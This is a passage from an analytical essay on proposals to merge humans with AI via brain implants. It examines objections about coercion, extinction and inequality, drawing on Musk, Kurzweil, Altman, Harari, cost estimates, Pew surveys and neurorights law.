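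| Kurzweil | Perhaps not for long | In principle | In his view everything that matters, because a person is a pattern | Mostly buyers, within limits set by governments |

Musk and the later Altman give the most reassuring answers to the first question. Kurzweil's answer is less clear. Torres quotes him as saying that if you choose not to upgrade yourself, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate", and sums this up as "Become posthuman or die out." But Kurzweil also expects upgrades to extend life enormously, so he may only have meant that people who refuse them will die at the usual age. That would be sad for them, but they wouldn't be anyone's victims, and their children could refuse as well.

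Musk's position is weaker on the second question. He told Tim Urban that anyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, but in Wait But Why he also describes the alternative as being "effectively useless or like a pet". Nobody would be forced to have surgery, but the offer isn't voluntary in the sense Sutton presumably meant.

Free choices can also lead to a result that hardly anyone wants. Imagine a hundred people, only one of whom wants to live in a world with brain implants. The second would rather nobody had one, but will get one to avoid falling behind as soon as one other person has. The third will hold out until two people have them, the fourth until three do, and so on. Once the first person gets an implant, all hundred end up with one, although 99 would have preferred a world without any.

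The result is fragile, because the process would stop at two people if the third waited until three others had implants. Whether merging stays voluntary therefore depends a lot on how much people lose by refusing. Johnson thought they would lose nearly everything, and he meant this as a reason to get started, but it is also the best reason to doubt that people would have a choice.

Kurzweil's whole answer to the third question depends on whether an uploaded mind is the same person, which has long been disputed. An implant that leaves the brain alone is safer in this respect. Sutton, however, told Patel that a digital mind that absorbs knowledge from outside might pick up viruses or hidden goals, so that the new material "could be your destruction rather than your increment in knowledge". He was thinking of AIs that learn from their own copies, but a person who let an AI write to their brain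 would run the same risk.

None of the four proposed asking the public. Altman came closest in 2017, with his vague call for worldwide coordination. Musk imagined billions of "human-AI symbiotes" making decisions about the future together, which would exclude people who had declined the implant. He may have assumed that nearly everyone would want one, but the few who didn't would still live under decisions made by the rest.

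The charge is strongest against Johnson, who welcomed the possibility of unrecognizable successors and saw little future for anyone who stayed as they were. It is fairly strong against the Altman of 2017, and also against Kurzweil unless he is right that the successors are us. It is weakest against Musk in his early Neuralink years, because he wanted to keep the human brain and didn't expect that people who refused to merge would disappear.

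### What the defenders can say

The charge doesn't fit Musk well. By his own account, he started OpenAI because he was appalled by someone who didn't mind if AI replaced people, and he recommended merging because he thought replacement was otherwise likely. Critics can say that his plan would fail, or that it would change people more than he admits. Urban, who admired the plan, wrote that Neuralink "wants to redefine what future humans will be". But a plan to prevent replacement isn't a plan to cause it, even if it might fail. Vox makes this distinction and places Musk with the transhumanists, who want to keep some version of humanity going, though it adds that his position may have changed since.

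Kurzweil's defense is that people have always extended themselves with tools. Torres accepts much of this, tracing the merging of humans and technology back to the stone tools of *Homo habilis* and mentioning pacemakers and cochlear implants, but distinguishes technologies that enhance "humanity as humanity" from those that turn people into something completely different. The distinction is sensible, but the line is hard to place. Vox adds to the critics' difficulty by noting that humans have never been a fixed category, since even farming changed the shape of our jaws. Still, some cases are clear even if the line is vague. A cochlear implant is obviously an enhancement, and a mind that exists only as software is at least far from borderline.

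The word "extinction" also covers two different events. *Homo sapiens* would end if everyone chose to upload and survived the process, and it would also end if AI killed everyone, but people would die only in the second case. Someone could reasonably regret the first, for example because they value human bodies or expect uploaded people to lose something important. But calling both outcomes extinction makes Altman sound indifferent between them, when he described the first as the way to avoid the second.

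On May 1, 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres thinks he was trying to calm people worried about layoffs. He may also have been thinking of the trial, where three days earlier Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all". But both are guesses about his motives, and a reassuring statement can also be sincere. The post fits his 2025 essay, in which alignment comes first and merging is something some people choose. The post doesn't rule out merging, since "augment" could easily include a brain implant.

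Torres has better evidence against the post in OpenAI's definition of AGI. The company was founded to build AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could augment people, but an employer could also use it to replace them, and "highly autonomous" is an odd way to describe a tool.

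## The objection that merger would leave most people behind

Merging with AI might benefit only a few people, even if it worked and nobody was forced into it. Critics fear that enhanced people would become a permanent ruling class, that workers would have to get implants to keep their jobs, and that the companies running the devices would gain power over their users.

### Harari's superhumans

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known version of the objection in his book *Homo Deus*. In an NPR interview republished in MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?* (2017), he says that treatments that repair memory damaged by Alzheimer's disease will very likely also improve healthy memory, so doctors will move from healing the sick to "upgrading the healthy". He predicts that only a small elite will be able to afford the upgrades at first, which will turn economic inequality into biological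 inequality. Harari considers this almost impossible to reverse because the rich "really will be far more capable than everybody else".

The first step is less certain than it sounds, because patients with intact memory gained very little from Berger's stimulation. The later steps also need an explanation of why everyone else would put up with the result.

Harari argues that elites looked after the poor in the twentieth century because they needed soldiers and workers, and that AI could remove that need. In a passage that the Israeli website Madan reproduces, he compares countries such as India and Brazil to a long train, with the elite in first class and hundreds of millions of people crowded into third. He writes that the most efficient strategy in this century may be to "let go of the useless third-class cars". The Long and Short's *Superhuman after all* quotes another passage, in which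 some elites conclude that "upgrading a handful of superhumans" makes more sense than providing health care for the masses.

Harari's forecast probably underrates the other reasons governments have for helping people. Rich democracies spend large sums on pensioners, who neither fight nor work, partly because pensioners vote. For the forecast to come true, ordinary people would therefore have to lose their political power as well as their jobs.

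Harari has been less certain than some of his readers. *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016) reports that Harari saw this outcome only "as a distant possibility". In *Is inequality about to get worse?*, published in the Kenyan daily Nation, he calls it "one possible future" that people can still prevent. By 2021 he was warning on *60 Minutes* of "real biological inequality" in the coming decades. *Uploading inequality* (Steyn, 2021) quotes that warning, then states as fact that technology will create a new species and split humanity into castes.

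A reviewer of *Homo Deus* in Times Higher Education replied that technology has always been unequal, so Harari was describing a larger version of an old pattern. The reviewer's example was HIV, which Western medicine can control but which "continues to be a death sentence" in Africa. This claim was out of date, because more than ten million Africans were taking HIV drugs by the time the book came out. But they had waited years longer than patients in rich countries. The example supports both sides, since the gap narrowed but many people died waiting.

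### Employers and device makers

The objection about jobs applies even if no elite intends harm. If implants made accountants faster, an employer could promote the fastest ones without mentioning implants. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* notes that several American states have banned employers from requiring implanted devices. Under such laws, workers could still feel pressure to get implants if they saw that colleagues who had them were promoted more often.

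The companies that run the devices could also gain power over their users, who may need an operation to switch to another maker, whereas changing phone companies can take an afternoon. The maker could raise its subscription price, change what the device does or go out of business. Second Sight, an American company whose retinal implants gave blind people some vision, stopped supporting them when it ran into financial trouble. Its users still had the hardware in their eyes but could no longer count on repairs.

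A device that can also write to the brain gives its maker more power. Urban worried in Wait But Why that a hacker might change someone's thoughts or vote without the person knowing. He expected a huge "brain security" industry to defend against this. But the company that runs the device would already have the access a hacker wants, and a security industry that works for such companies wouldn't protect users from them.

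### The promise and the price

Musk answered that "everyone who wants" an AI extension could have one. His plan depended on this because it relied on billions of human–AI pairs to hold one another in check. If only a few thousand people could afford an implant at first, and it worked as well as he hoped, those people would have the concentrated power he feared. By his own reasoning, merger would be most dangerous in its early years. He didn't explain how to get from the first few thousand users to billions.

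Kurzweil argues that technologies are expensive only while they work badly. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, a 2017 Council on Foreign Relations discussion, he said that only the wealthy can have them "at a point in time where they don't work", and that "by the time they work well, they're virtually free". His main example was the smartphone, of which there were then 3 billion. He said the price of information technology falls by 50 percent a year.

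Kurzweil could strengthen this reply by emphasizing that the first users of a brain implant would pay for its development and take most of the medical risk. If the early devices are unreliable, people left behind for a few years might be better off.

Kurzweil also accepts that some inequality will remain. In *Will Technology Help or Hinder the Gap Between the Haves and Have-Nots?*, Solman (2012) asked him whether the gap between people like the two of them and everyone else would close. Kurzweil expected richer people to keep buying "more unique forms of proprietary information", but thought that free, open-source versions would let everybody live very well. In his 2024 book he writes that the idea of wealthy elites hoarding the new abundance rests on "a misunderstanding", to which Honigmann replied by asking whether Kurzweil had ever met any of the wealthy elite.

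The gap could last even if nobody hoards enhancements. Ting and Kurzweil (2014) debated this in *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, an exchange of letters on Kurzweil's website. Joseph Ting, a public health academic in Queensland, accepted that phones had spread around the world. But he pointed out that the newest iPhone was still much better than the phone an average person in sub-Saharan Africa could buy, and that networks there were often slower. Both phones improve every year but the gap between them remains, and he expected the same of enhancements.

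### A $40,000 implant

How long most people would have to wait for an affordable implant depends on how fast the price falls. Suppose an implant costs $40,000 at launch and most people can afford it once it costs $1,000. If the price falls by 20 percent a year, that takes about 16.5 years. Someone who was 40 at launch would be 56 when they could buy one, with much of their career behind them. At Kurzweil's rate of 50 percent a year, the wait would be about 5.3 years.

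How much the wait matters depends on what the implant does. In the first two rows of the table, an early user earned the same as everyone else before getting the implant. In the last row, manufacturers release a better model every year at $40,000, early users always have the newest one, and everyone else buys an old model once its price falls to $1,000.

| What happens | Early users' lead after 16.5 years | Early users' lead after 5.3 years | What happens next |
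|---|---|---|---|
| The implant raises pay once, by 20 percent | 20 percent more pay | 20 percent more pay | The gap in pay closes as soon as others get the implant |
| The implant makes pay grow by 5 percent a year, while other people's pay stays flat | 2.2 times the pay | 1.3 times the pay | Everyone's pay now grows equally fast, so the ratio stays and the gap in dollars widens |
| Each year's model is 10 percent better than the last | A device 4.8 times as good | A device 1.7 times as good | The lead lasts as long as the models keep improving |

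Kurzweil's reply mostly works for the first row, which is the case he has in mind. An early user who normally earns $50,000 would come out $125,000 ahead over 16.5 years after paying for the implant, which is a lot of money but not enough to create a new caste. In the other two rows the lead compounds, and everyone else improves as prices fall but doesn't catch up. The rate also matters a great deal, because at Kurzweil's rate even the compounding leads are modest, about the size of many existing pay differences.

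But people might not have to wait for the price to fall. Musk told Rogan that cost wasn't a serious problem because people would earn far more after getting the implant. If it raises a $50,000 salary by $10,000, the extra pay would cover a $40,000 loan at 8 percent interest in about five years. Banks would probably lend on those terms. This is a good answer for workers in rich countries, but if the extra pay comes from outperforming colleagues, it will shrink as the colleagues get implants too, and the workers will still have to repay their loans.

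This answer is much worse for someone who earns $2,000 a year. The same 20 percent raise would bring in $400, an eighth of the first year's interest. That person would have to wait for the $1,000 model, so the worst divide might be between countries.

Kurzweil's version of merger raises another difficulty, because users would rent extra brain capacity in the cloud. VentureBeat's *Rich people will be thousands of times smarter than poor people* recounts how its writer asked him after a talk what would happen when a billionaire could rent far more capacity than anyone else. Kurzweil replied that a girl in Africa with a $30 smartphone already has access to the world's knowledge, and that brain capacity would be just as accessible.

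Falling prices don't affect this kind of gap. If one person spends $40,000 a year on capacity and another spends $1,000, the first gets 40 times as much, whether the price is high or low. But 40 times the capacity needn't make anyone 40 times as intelligent. The article's alarming title is based on the assumption that intelligence would rise roughly in proportion to capacity. A person who already has plenty of capacity might gain very little from more, though nobody knows how quickly the returns would diminish.

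### How an implant differs from a phone

Phones got cheaper because their parts did, but much of the price of an implant would be for surgery, and the price of surgeons, nurses and operating rooms doesn't halve every year. Suppose half of the invented $40,000 pays for the operation and hospital care and stays the same, while the device gets cheaper by 20 percent a year. After 16.5 years the total would still be $20,500, and it could never fall below $20,000. Surgical robots might make the operation cheaper, as Musk hopes, but patients would still need scans, anesthesia and someone to deal with complications.

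Implants also need more upkeep than smartphones. Batteries wear out, electrodes shift or get covered in scar tissue, and new hardware means another operation. Many people in poor countries own secondhand smartphones from richer ones, but there is unlikely to be much of a market for used brain implants. Health insurance may pay for a paralyzed person's device, but it has little reason to pay for a healthy person's. If the AI it connects to requires a subscription, even a cheap implant could be expensive to use.

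These problems apply less to devices that don't require surgery. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil expects nanorobots to reach the brain through the capillaries, so his comparison with phones suits his own device better than Neuralink's, though his device doesn't exist. A headband like Conduit's could probably get cheaper much as phones did, if it works. Even then, a lower price isn't guaranteed, and Kernel's first helmets cost far more than Johnson had hoped.

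HIV drugs may be a better guide than phones. In 2000 a year's treatment cost around $10,000 per patient, and within a decade or so it cost a small fraction of that in poor countries. The price fell after generic manufacturers started competing, activists pressured patent holders, and foreign donors paid much of the bill. So medical technology can reach poor people, but usually only through deliberate effort. Donors seem unlikely to be as generous in helping healthy people think faster.

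### What Americans told Pew

Most Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center in March 2016, a few months before Musk's house cat remarks, didn't want a brain chip and expected chips to increase inequality. The survey, reported in Pew's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities*, described a surgically implanted chip that would give healthy people "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information in everyday life". Cone's (2016) *A third of U.S. adults say they'd be enthusiastic about a microchip* gives the sample as 4,726 adults.

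Pew asked again in November 2021 and published the results in March 2022. It surveyed 10,260 adults about chips that would let people process information more quickly and accurately, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*.

| Answer | 2016 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Would want a chip | 32% | 20% |
| Would not want one | 66% | 78% |
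| Chips are meddling with nature and cross a line | 51% | 63% |
| People will use chips before anyone fully understands the effects | 74% | 78% |
| Chips will increase inequality | 73% | 57% |

Pew asked different questions in the two years, so the last row doesn't show that people had stopped worrying about inequality. In 2016 it asked whether inequality was likely to rise because only the wealthy would have implants. In 2021 it asked people to suppose that chips were already widespread, and let them answer that the gap between rich and poor would stay about the same, which 30 percent did. Only 10 percent thought chips would reduce the gap. Most people expected it to widen even with widespread chips, which, if anything, counts more strongly against Kurzweil's reply than the 2016 result does.

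The drop in the share who wanted a chip is also hard to interpret, since the 2021 question didn't mention concentration, which many people would like to improve. Still, both surveys found a clear majority against having a chip.

In 2021, 60 percent of American adults thought that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread, three times the share who wanted one. This makes Musk's promise of a device for "everyone who wants" one look less reassuring, since it might reach a fifth of American adults if people choose freely, and many more if they are afraid of falling behind. Kurzweil would expect people to change their minds. He told Science Friday that when people say they would never connect their brain to the cloud, he points out that they once didn't expect to carry phones either. He may be right, but people often carry a phone partly because life without one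 has become difficult, and critics fear the same will happen with implants.

The survey results also suggest that even if chips were free, religious people and women would be less likely to get them, and so less likely to gain any power the chips conferred. In 2016, 44 percent of people with low religious commitment wanted a chip, compared with 24 percent of the most religious. In 2021, 20 percent of men and 6 percent of women thought widespread chips would be good for society.

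People were much more positive about medical uses, and 77 percent favored chips that help paralyzed people move. Just over half said chips would be more acceptable without surgery.

All of this describes American opinion before ChatGPT, which came out a year after the second survey. When Neuralink announced its first human implant in January 2024, Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* reused the 2021 answers. Since then, using AI every day might have made people keener on a faster connection to it, or more wary of one.

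### Neurorights and other rules

Governments have done more to protect people's brain data than to decide who should get enhancements. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the reform. The amendment therefore gives users some protection against device makers.

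Chile's constitutional reform doesn't directly address the prospect of an enhanced class. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who campaigned for the reform, has proposed five "neurorights", including fair access to mental augmentation, but the constitutional text leaves that one out.

UNESCO adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology at Samarkand in November 2025, after six years of work, according to Smedley (2025). A UNESCO brochure lists "social inequality from uneven access" among the risks, along with ethical concerns about enhancement. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that the agency wants governments to prevent misuse at work, watch for products that foster dependency and ensure fair access to therapeutic devices. Fair access to therapy would help many patients, but Harari worries about healthy people who buy enhancements.

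The standard covers a device's whole life, including disposal, which might help people whose implant maker goes bankrupt. But it isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out. Harari told NPR that only global rules could deal with these problems, because no country can solve them alone.

Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls for freeing AI from monopolies and for action to "break the equivalence between technical power and the right to govern", according to a summary by the Vatican's Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life. That is close to the objection about a ruling class. But the Pope also criticizes transhumanism for treating progress as the overcoming of human limits, so he would presumably still object if everyone could get an implant for free.

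### Merging into fewer people

Musk and his critics both assume that a successful merger would produce many enhanced individuals. *The Merge We're Not Ready For*, an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation in August 2026, questions this "assumption of scale". It suggests that people under pressure from very advanced technology might fuse with one another, leaving fewer and fewer separate beings.

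The essay's evidence comes mostly from fiction. In Greg Egan's story "Closer", a couple swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and become a single mind. In Grace Walker's novel *The Merge*, a government effectively forces pairs of people to share one body. The essay ends with J. G. Ballard's *The Unlimited Dream Company*, whose hero sets about absorbing a whole town, and with the prospect of a humanity reduced to one person. It also lists analogies from physics, such as Ostwald ripening, in which large crystals grow as small ones dissolve.

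The essay identifies a weakness in Musk's plan. A thousand independent people can restrain one another, but they would lose that check if they shared their thoughts so closely that they acted as one. Such a group might also outcompete everyone outside it, even if implants were cheap and equally good for everyone. Handing out more implants wouldn't fix that and could make it easier for the group to grow. The essay draws on novels and crystals, which can't establish that any of this is likely, and it doesn't discuss what merging would cost or who would have access to it.

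### Cheap AI without an implant

The objection has weakened in one respect since 2016, because powerful AI turned out not to require an implant. On *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects his recent talks, Kurzweil calls technology a "leveler" and says that anyone online can now use the smartest systems for a small subscription. That slightly overstates access, but chatbots did reach a billion people far faster than any brain device could have. If Bostrom is right that a brain link adds little to what a screen can do, the hypothetical $40,000 implant would buy mostly convenience, and people without one wouldn't be far behind.

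However, much of the objection applies equally to AI on a laptop. VentureBeat's point about renting brain capacity is also true of renting AI. A company that can pay for ten thousand AI agents has a large advantage over a person with one chatbot, even if both use the same model. That advantage may compound if the agents earn money that pays for more agents.

Harari's argument about the train also holds without implants. Elites lose their reason to care about workers when machines can do the work, and cheaper AI makes that happen sooner. The girl with the smartphone can then ask an excellent chatbot anything and still be unable to find a job. In *Is inequality about to get worse?*, Nation reports Harari's warning that authority might shift to a small elite that owns the technology, and access to a chatbot helps least with ownership.

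Altman's 2021 plan to tax companies and land comes closer to addressing this objection than Musk's implant does. The plan would give people an income when they couldn't earn one, provided governments were willing and able to collect the tax. An implant wouldn't give anyone a share of the profits, and its owner would still have to rent the AI it connects to.
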